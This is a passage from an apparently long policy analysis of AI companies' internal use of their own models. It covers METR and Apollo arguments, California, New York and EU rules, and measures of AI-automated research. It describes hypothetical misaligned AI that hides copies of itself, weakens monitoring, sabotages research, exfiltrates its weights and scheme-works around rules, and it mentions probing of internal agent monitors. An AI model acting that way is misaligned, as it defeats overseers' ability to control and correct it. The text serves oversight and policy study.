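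Their other objection concerns AI takeover rather than everyday faults. Public use reveals rare problems by giving them many chances to occur. But if none of 800 million conversations gives a model a real opportunity to escape human control, they provide no direct evidence of what it would do with one. The April episode showed that training on human approval can produce a model that seeks approval at the user's expense, but not whether a more capable model would hide the same tendency until it was safe to act on it. OpenAI restored the old version in about a day, and GPT-4o had no means of preventing this, but the same remedy might not work on a more capable model.

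## The 2025 argument that risk begins before release, and the first rules on internal use

People who criticised the launches of Bing, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly wanted more testing before release. In January 2025, METR made a different complaint in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR thought that companies and outside testers, itself included, were relying too much on pre-release testing, which comes too late because a powerful model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it.

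Cotra's 2022 story about Alex had implied that risk begins before release, since Alex can take over without the public ever using it. METR applied the point to real companies' policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which focused on what a company should do before it releases a model.

### Harm without a release

Testing before sale works well for cars, toys and medicines because they mainly endanger the people who use them. METR thought powerful AI was more like dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology. Governments require laboratories to secure these long before anyone uses them, because an accident or theft can hurt people who never used them.

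The most familiar danger is theft. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and someone who steals the company's research secrets can build another model. Testing before release does little to prevent this. METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from public use or tell its staff to stop using it, but the weights are still worth stealing for as long as the company keeps them.

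Employees could also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. METR doubted that the public would want a few people deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. Tests that a company runs after employees have started using a model cannot prevent what those employees have already done with it.

METR's remaining worry was misalignment, as in Cotra's scenario. A misaligned model used inside the company might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers, or gain human supporters through persuasion or threats. Some of this could start during training, before the company has a finished model to test.

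Secrecy makes all of these dangers worse, because the public bears a risk it does not know about and cannot prepare for. METR gave the example of an image generator with its restrictions removed. If only the company knows that the model can produce a convincing photograph of anything, anyone who misuses it can more easily fool other people, who do not know to be suspicious of photographs.

METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and not to build the model if their safeguards could not handle it. It asked them to secure their existing weights before developing something stronger, and to monitor how employees and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) behave inside the company. It also called on companies to publish how they decide to build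 larger models, disclose dangerous capabilities, and protect whistleblowers much better. METR did not ask companies to reveal everything, since keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection from thieves.

METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary and did not mean for any of this to replace it. The evidence for the dangers is uneven. Theft and misuse by employees happen in every industry that has valuable secrets. Unlike these risks, the danger from the model itself depends on a theory about AI systems' goals, and in January 2025 the evidence for that danger came mostly from experiments.

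Testing before internal use can also fail in the same ways as testing before release. OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o before a launch party. Engineers waiting for a better coding tool could put similar pressure on the staff who test a model before internal use, and no customer or journalist would notice if the company cut the testing short.

### What is different about a model at work inside its own company

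Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) made the case at greater length in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They defined internal deployment as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization", and discussed only the most advanced general systems.

They expected an internal model to differ from its public version. It might have fewer safeguards. Companies already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. It might also have much wider permissions, such as reading and changing the company's code, starting experiments on the company's chips, and altering the systems that train or supervise the model's successor. An employee might be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, for example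 to tell it always to act in that employee's interest.

A company also has weaker reasons to fix such a model. Rude or unreliable products drive customers away, but its own engineers may put up with a tool that behaves oddly if it saves them a day's work. Stix and colleagues admitted that much of this was speculation, because companies had published so little about how they used their models.

Their main concern was a company that uses its model to do AI research. The model helps build a better one by writing code, suggesting ideas and running experiments. The better model then takes over the work, and people do a smaller share of it with each new model. Researchers have discussed this feedback loop for decades as an "intelligence explosion".

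Stix and colleagues roughly calculated its effect. They assumed that better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, and supposed that an AI researcher could cut it to a ninth. A year's normal progress would then take six months, because two cuts to a third make a ninth. They described this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. Tripling the rate would cut the computing power needed to a twenty-seventh each year, and a year's normal progress would take four months.

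Either way, the calculation assumes that the model speeds up research by a constant amount. It does not show that any model can do this, or that the easy improvements will not run out. But it explains why they thought oversight would get harder. A company has an incentive to use each new model as soon as it beats the old one, so its staff have less and less time to check each model before the next arrives.

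### Two ways it could go wrong

The 2025 argument includes a scenario in which a company gives its AI system the broad task of improving AI research. The system makes training three times cheaper, so managers give it bigger projects and more freedom. Then ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down, and people argue about changing its goals. The system quietly works around a rule and gets better results, so it learns to do it again. Eventually it hides copies of itself, weakens the monitoring, and passes its aims on to its successors. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies may be at work across the company and its partners.

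This closely resembles Cotra's account of how training rewards the wrong behaviour. But Alex gained much of its opportunity to do damage when Magma connected it to the internet and sold what it made, while the system in this story can do most of its damage while it is used only inside the research department.

In the other scenario, which does not require a misaligned AI, an executive and a few trusted researchers have sole access to the next model and start using it to gain power. Coups have usually needed many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plan. A small group with a sufficiently capable AI system could do without most of them. Outsiders might get no warning, because a company can improve its software without building a visible new data centre.

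Stix and colleagues called these scenarios hypothetical. Their best evidence for AI scheming, in which a system hides its pursuit of the wrong goals, was some incompetent attempts in controlled experiments. The more basic claim that a model can harm outsiders before its release has had much stronger support since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

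### Why a company might stop selling its best model

Stix and colleagues predicted that companies would increasingly keep their best models to themselves, perhaps permanently. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive people a company employs. If a model could do their work, a company might gain more from using it as the equivalent of millions of extra researchers than from selling subscriptions to it. The company might also want to keep competitors from using the model, or even from learning what it can do.

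They thought a "winner takes all" market would strengthen this temptation, since the first company to build human-level AI might gain a lead that nobody could close. They cited the *International AI Safety Report* for the idea of such a market, but the report's explanation partly favors releasing the model. A model is expensive to train but costs only a few cents per query to run, so the company with the best model can capture the market by selling cheaply to a huge number of customers. The argument for keeping the model inside depends on the research feedback being worth more than those sales, and nobody had shown that in 2025.

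*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows how a gap between internal and public models might look. The leading company in the story, OpenBrain, uses a model called Agent-1 to speed up its own research by 50%. By January 2027 it has a successor, Agent-2, which it does not release. The company cites the model's dangers, but mainly wants to use it for research. Only a small group at the company and in the US government know what Agent-2 can do, along with Chinese spies, who steal the model.

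OpenBrain then builds Agent-3. In July, when other American companies are approaching the level OpenBrain had reached in January, it publicly releases a smaller and cheaper version called Agent-3-mini. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and most people first hear about that model's dangers from a leaked memo. Throughout this period, OpenBrain earns money from the public while keeping its best model internal.

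### Whether competition keeps the gap small

The obvious objection is that companies cannot afford to hold back their best models, because they need income from new ones. A rival may also catch up within months, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1, so a company that withholds its best model for a year may find an equally good one already on sale.

The known intervals between internal use and release are inconclusive. Anthropic had the first Claude for about ten months before releasing it, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven. Stix and colleagues also cited Voice Engine, a voice-imitating model that they say OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. This slightly overstates their case, because OpenAI was already using Voice Engine for ChatGPT's spoken replies in 2023, and its 2024 announcement was a preview of voice copying for a few partners. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool that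 writes software tests, only on its own Facebook and Instagram code.

These cases show that a company can use a model for months before outsiders get it, but not that companies hold back for the reason Apollo's researchers predicted. Anthropic said it feared a race, OpenAI was testing GPT-4 and preparing its servers, and fraudsters could obviously have used Voice Engine. The two longest delays for general chatbots also began before ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake. Because companies choose which delays to reveal, nobody can work out a typical one from these examples.

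The reply was probably right about timing in 2025, when competition was pushing companies to release models faster than in 2022. But it only partly answers the argument. A thief, a dishonest employee or a misaligned model could do harm in a two-week gap before release. A company can also satisfy its customers with a weaker model, as OpenBrain does, while its own staff use a better one.

A fixed gap between internal use and release would also hide more progress as research sped up. By the calculation above, a public model six months behind the internal one normally needs about 1.7 times as much computing power for the same performance. If AI research doubles the pace of progress, it would need about three times as much. The gap could therefore shrink by a third, to four months, and the difference in capability would still grow.

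### What Apollo's researchers recommended

Stix and colleagues looked at how governments handle other dangerous research, especially on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. In those fields developers face rules about who may handle a substance, and what they must report, well before they have a product. The recommendations for AI companies followed the same pattern:

- Companies should extend their safety policies to internal use, and test a model for scheming before employees start to rely on it.
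- They should decide who may use the most capable systems and for what, with more access for people who need it and possibly security clearances.
- A dedicated team should monitor internal use day to day, and a separate board should oversee the decisions.
- They should write a system card before internal deployment and share the important parts with cleared employees and government agencies.
- They should agree with governments on what to do in an emergency.

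The researchers suggested that governments might offer energy or better security in return for this information. Such an incentive may be necessary, because the companies they worried about most had the strongest reasons to withhold it. An internal board would not help much in their second scenario if its members answered to the executive misusing the model.

### California's rules

California was the first American state to regulate internal use of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above 500 million dollars and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers catastrophic risks, roughly those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people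 or do a billion dollars of damage. The listed causes include a model escaping its developer's control.

| What the developer must do | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Review it at least once a year | Everyone |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | By the time outsiders get the model | Everyone |
| Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
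| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The Office, or for the urgent cases a suitable authority |

In the framework, the developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. METR had asked for almost exactly this eight months earlier.

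But the public sees only the general plan. The developer submits its quarterly summaries confidentially, and they are exempt from California's public records law, according to Plural Policy's copy of the bill. From 2027 the Office will publish an anonymised annual report on safety incidents, according to a California Legislature analysis. The company owes a transparency report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to someone else. If Magma were in California and kept Alex in-house, it would have to report the risks to the state but not disclose Alex's existence to the public.

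Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found other weaknesses in the law. It does not define "extensively", so a company can decide for itself when internal use is extensive enough to need a review. It does not specify which changes to a model require a new disclosure between quarterly reports, although an internal model can change every week. The state receives summaries rather than test results and cannot independently check them. The law does protect some employees who report dangers, and this may be the best check available because those employees can compare a summary with what actually happens.

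### New York and a federal proposal

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law and likewise requires quarterly confidential summaries and a public framework that covers internal use. Kwon and Casper identified three main differences as of January 2026. In New York, developers must register, so the state knows whom to ask, and must report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. The act also has no whistleblower protections of its own.

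Both state laws therefore impose duties on internal use as well as release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced the day Newsom signed SB 53, would have the government evaluate models for scheming and loss of control, but Kwon and Casper concluded that it could be enforced only once a company releases a system to outsiders. It would therefore leave out internal use, where Apollo's researchers expected these dangers to arise. Officials could demand code and weights, but only if they already knew which company to investigate.

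### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

The European Union's AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, and whether the Act applies to it is an open question. The legal memo *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the fullest treatment. Pistillo, who co-wrote the Apollo report, thinks the Act covers most internal use, but he also sets out the opposing arguments.

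The difficulty begins with the distinction between models and systems. A general-purpose AI model is a trained network that can do many kinds of task. A system is one or more models plus the software that lets people use them and lets the models act, such as a chat window or access to a code library. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that put a *system* into service in the Union, which Article 3 defines to include supplying it "for own use". This seems to cover an American developer whose engineers use an internal coding agent in an EU office.

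The Act's duties to assess large-scale risks apply to general-purpose *models*, though, and for these Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. Most people would not say that a company places a model on the market by letting its own staff use it. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo's best answer relies on Recital 97. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them.) Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market if the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model can do little on its own, so nearly every internal model that does useful work is part of a system. He adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover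 a company's internal use of narrow, weaker AI systems but not of the strongest general ones.

The same recital contains an awkward exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to anything it offers customers and do not affect anyone's rights. A developer could argue that an internal research assistant fits this description, but a regulator could reply that a model that writes the code for next year's chatbot is essential to the company's main product. The regulator's argument gets stronger as models do more of the research, but no court has ruled on it.

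The other main dispute is over Article 2(6), which exempts AI that a company has developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". If improving AI counts as scientific research, this could exempt the use that worries Apollo's researchers most. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, arguing that the word "sole" excludes a general model that also helps the legal department, and that another recital treats product-oriented research as a separate category that the exemption does not cover.

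He borrows from the EU's rules on chemicals to tell the two kinds of research apart. Those rules treat work as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and they treat scaling up a production process as product development. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's training methods would not. This is sensible, but the EU's data protection law offers another possible comparison. It takes a broad view of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work, and a company's lawyers would surely prefer it. The research exemptions remain in the Act after its July 2026 amendment, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

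The Act applies to a foreign company if its staff in the EU use the system or if people there use the system's output. A company could try to avoid this by keeping its best model away from its EU offices, but it would find it harder to keep out everything the model had helped to make. It is unclear, though, whether a finished chatbot counts as the "output" of the internal system that helped to train it.

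### Models on their way to the European market

The dispute matters most for a model that its developer never releases in Europe. If the company plans to sell the model there, its duties start before release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. It asks them to assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge those risks acceptable.

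The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of large-scale risk. Companies that sign it must report to regulators how they have used the model, including to develop, supervise or test other models, and outline how they plan to improve it over the next six months.

This would give the European authorities more technical detail than California gets, but later. Kwon and Casper note that the detailed report is due when the company places the model on the market, and that until then regulators must rely mostly on the company's general safety framework. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a new assessment. An official could learn on launch day that the model had been rewriting the company's training software for six months, when it is too late to ask for any precautions.

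### What companies should disclose

California and New York require summaries of the risks from internal use but largely let companies decide what the summaries contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposed a list of questions under four headings: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has, and who is in charge.

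Apollo's researchers had defined internal use as covering only systems available exclusively inside the company. Charnock and colleagues began by changing this definition to cover any model that a company uses for privileged work, such as AI research, training data, safety tests or the maintenance of important infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. This definition is better for regulators because a publicly available chatbot can still do damage through permissions that only its developer can give it. A company also should not be able to end its duty to report on a model's internal use by releasing the model.

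If a company will answer only a few questions, they would start with these:

1. What worrying behaviour does it watch for in its models, and what will it do if it finds some?
2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to internal models?
4. What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The second question is directly about the internal-public gap. The fourth is probably the most revealing because the answer can be a number. If a company reports 90 percent one quarter and 40 percent the next, regulators learn a lot about how fast it is handing over control, whatever it writes about its commitment to safety.

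Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. Reports tied to a new model's release would miss work that never leads to one. The public would get a general account, and regulators or trusted outside experts would get the sensitive details.

They took the objections to public reporting seriously. A description of the monitoring system could help a thief, or a misaligned model, get around it. Companies might avoid examining their own practices closely if they had to publish what they found. They might also use a competitor's worse practices to excuse their own. And if one company reveals that it has moved a large share of its chips to internal research, others may rush to do the same. Private reports reduce most of these problems while still letting a regulator object to weak safeguards, which is presumably their purpose.

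A company could understate what its models do in a private report, and no outsider would be able to tell. Charnock and colleagues thought that companies had little incentive to lie, because a written record could be used against them later. That offers some protection against lies, but much less against a company that sincerely but wrongly believes its monitoring works. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. He found several weaknesses that were new to the company, so no quarterly summary would have included them.

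### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can find such faults only if a company gives them access. In May 2026 METR published the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

In September 2026 two companies promised to go further. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to embed evaluators from independent organisations and coordinate on the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others. Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

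Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. A company gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by pausing, and it can keep its lead. Evaluators who work at the company every day could also track a model as it changes, which is not possible with a test on a fixed date.

How much outside evaluators achieve will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on whether anyone has to act on their advice. Kwon and Casper compare AI companies with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data. Those inspectors report to a regulator that can order a plant to shut down. Neither California nor New York gives that power to an evaluator invited by a company, and a chief executive who promises it voluntarily can withdraw the promise.

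## How far AI companies now use their own models for research

Karnofsky wanted Magma to use any powerful system it had some reason to trust for alignment research first. By late 2026, companies that sold chatbots to hundreds of millions of people were also using their models heavily to build the next ones. But the few published figures suggest that most of this internal use goes into making models more capable and only a small part into making them safe.

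### Code, research tasks and an "intern"

Each company measures its internal use differently. The figures below for Anthropic come from its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* and from the index the company introduced that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

| Company | Date | Claim | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | More than 25 percent | New code that AI generates and engineers accept |
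| Google | April 2026 | 75 percent | New code |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80 percent | Merged lines of code that it can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | 26 percent | AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An "automated research intern" | Well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

Google's share covers the whole company, and most of Google's software has nothing to do with AI research. Anthropic's covers only code that engineers have merged into the shared codebase. Its leaders have publicly said 90 percent or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company-wide figure was between 70 and 90 percent, while Boris Cherny, the engineer behind Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code. The apparent growth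 from January's 70 percent to May's 80 percent might only reflect a change of definition.

Even the 80 percent figure is imprecise. Anthropic cannot trace every line that Claude writes, and other automatic tools produce some of the remaining lines, so people type less than a fifth of the code.

The September index is closer to what the 2022 plans described because it covers research as well as programming. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August.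 More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, so about two-thirds of the work was at AL3 itself. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months may exaggerate a smooth improvement because the scale has steps. If many tasks sit just below AL4, a slightly better model moves them all into AL4 at once. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, based on records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI assess AI's work and the lack of a standard method that other companies could follow.

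OpenAI has claimed a milestone rather than a share of work automated. On 6 September it said that, by its own measurements, it had a system that could do research tasks lasting a few days under human direction, with people still setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to step in. The system might therefore sit at AL3 or AL4 on Anthropic's scale, depending on how much help counts as supervision. The two companies' claims do not show which has automated more.

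A company's figures are more useful when it repeats the same measurement over time. In Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the tool's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Since the success rate rose, employee carelessness probably doesn't explain the drop in interventions.

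### From faster coding to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality.

The time researchers spend on other work also limits how much faster coding can help, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that half ten times faster. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

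Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to use the eightfold figure to estimate the gain in research, in a post whose assumptions some of his colleagues disputed. The discussion of the post focused on the same limit. If coding used to take half of the time, and the other half strictly limits what gets done, the amount of code could at most double. An eightfold increase means that the other work has also sped up, or that engineers now write a lot of code they would once have skipped. Anthropic's essay gives an example of such code. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, so probably nobody would have done it without Claude.

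Employees' own estimates are higher than most outside ones. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, which they had before outsiders did, than without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, some answers in informal Slack polls were as high as 12 times. METR (2026) had already criticised such evidence in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such gains. In one METR trial, AI tools had slowed software developers down.

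*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay that predates METR's inside look at Anthropic, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only one part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, that labour also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

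### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, a small METR team checked this by examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Much of the evidence is not public. The published report focuses on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a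 la IA* (2026).

The estimate depends a lot on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison.

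METR was confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from increasing its training compute faster than before. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, and AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as before.

That is a large effect, but not a doubling. It is therefore compatible with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, in which Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI. The card did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.)

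Anthropic's and METR's estimates differ partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 with the unreleased models added. Mowshowitz had always doubted that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but he accepted that someone who saw only the public models could argue this. He thinks the internal models' scores rule it out.

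Anthropic's policy treats a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a danger threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, and that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. Cotra, by then at METR, read her colleagues' assessment and thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold itself had been crossed. Even if she is right, Anthropic would not have to stop work, because since February its policy has made delay depend on what its competitors have and do.

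The public cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, admitted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

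METR takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had some reason to look fast, but it also had reason to avoid alarming regulators. The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own count of its code, because an outsider chose what to measure and could report when the company withheld something.

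METR's finding applies to one company. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even while its benchmark scores were rising. His reading and METR's finding could both be right, because a model can get much better at problems with a known answer before it gets better at the loosely defined work that fills a researcher's month. METR's estimate covers only problems with a known answer.

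### How companies divide their computing power

Mass release and research both need computing power, which is scarce. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about 7 billion dollars on computing power in 2024, roughly 5 billion on research and 2 billion on serving users. Most of the research money went on experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

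So the company with the most popular chatbot in the world used less than a third of its computing budget to serve users. This doesn't fit well with Sutskever's argument that serving customers takes away much of the larger companies' advantage in research. But ChatGPT had far fewer users in 2024 than in 2026, and the split may have changed since. The estimate also groups all research together, so it doesn't show how much computing power went to running models that did research.

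Anthropic reported that in one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. Within the research carried out by AI, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic called these estimates conservative and noted that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. An experiment on a model's honesty, for example, may use very little computing power compared with a training run. But the shares are small enough that safety research can hardly be the main thing Anthropic's models do inside the company.

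AI companies now use their own models a great deal for research. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any moment in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of that month's more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. Another system read records afterwards, flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 of the most urgent to people. The company thus already relies on AI to supervise AI, since people see only roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

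### Models at work on alignment

In April 2026 Anthropic published what it called the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is an old problem in alignment, and it matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The experiment has a lower and an upper reference score. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own. The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's result is the share of the gap that it closes:

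(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents that proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings closed 97 percent.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but their computing power cost only about $18,000, or around $22 an hour. If alignment consisted of problems like this one, a company could make a lot of progress for little money.

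It probably doesn't. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. An agent that can try hundreds of ideas against a fixed score may find one that works on that test and little else. In 2022, Cotra worried about cases where a judge can be fooled. Many of the hardest questions in alignment, such as whether a model is hiding its aims, have no score that everyone trusts.

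Anthropic says Claude is still poor at choosing what to work on. The company tried to measure a small part of this judgement using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, then compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's proposal better 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

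In these moments the researcher had chosen a poor next step, which made it easier for the models to do better than they would in ordinary research. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 is informative, but neither number shows that Claude has better judgement than the people it works with.

Outside researchers have found the same weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better, but the results show how a model could write nearly all of a laboratory's code and still reach scientific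 conclusions that aren't good enough to use.

### Cotra on using AI to make AI safe

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say publicly that they plan to have AI do more and more of their safety work. She thought the crucial step was reaching the point where people could be comfortable relying on what the AI produced. Until then, a company can either check everything, which slows the work down to human speed, or stop checking, which gives the AI the power to take over.

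She expects that once AI has automated most AI research, the progress of the next 10, 20 or 30 years will take perhaps a year or two, or even six months. The models might not be very dangerous at the start of that period, so she proposes using that time to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting society from later models.

She named two things that could keep this from working. AI might by then be excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else, in which case it could speed up the development of its successors but do little to protect anyone from them. And a leading company that redirects its models on its own gives up some of its lead over competitors. She hoped a clear public warning would let the companies act together. In 2022 she had described Magma using Alex to work on chips and better AI because those mattered for its profits. Companies still have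 that incentive, and a 6 percent share for safety is far short of the shift she wants.

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, published in January 2025, had already rebuilt the 2022 plan around AI labour. It reuses the name Magma for a responsible AI company and sets out what the company should prioritise. Clymer's Magma scales up aggressively until its models meaningfully speed up AI research. Before then, it puts most of its safety resources into preparation: raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI systems for safety research, and building extreme security. Magma could aim to replace its human safety researchers entirely with AI, help bring about a long, coordinated pause, or give up its place among the leading developers if that would do more good.

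Karnofsky's Magma starts with a lead and has to decide how to use it, while Clymer's has to keep up with its competitors. Alignment research by AI was one item on Karnofsky's list, alongside security, coordination and advice. In Clymer's 2025 version it is the main strategy, and people only have to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over alignment research. If a near-doubling of the pace counts as meaningful, METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has reached the end of Clymer's preparation period, but the experiments so far do not show that its models are ready for the handover.

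### The indicators Cotra wants published

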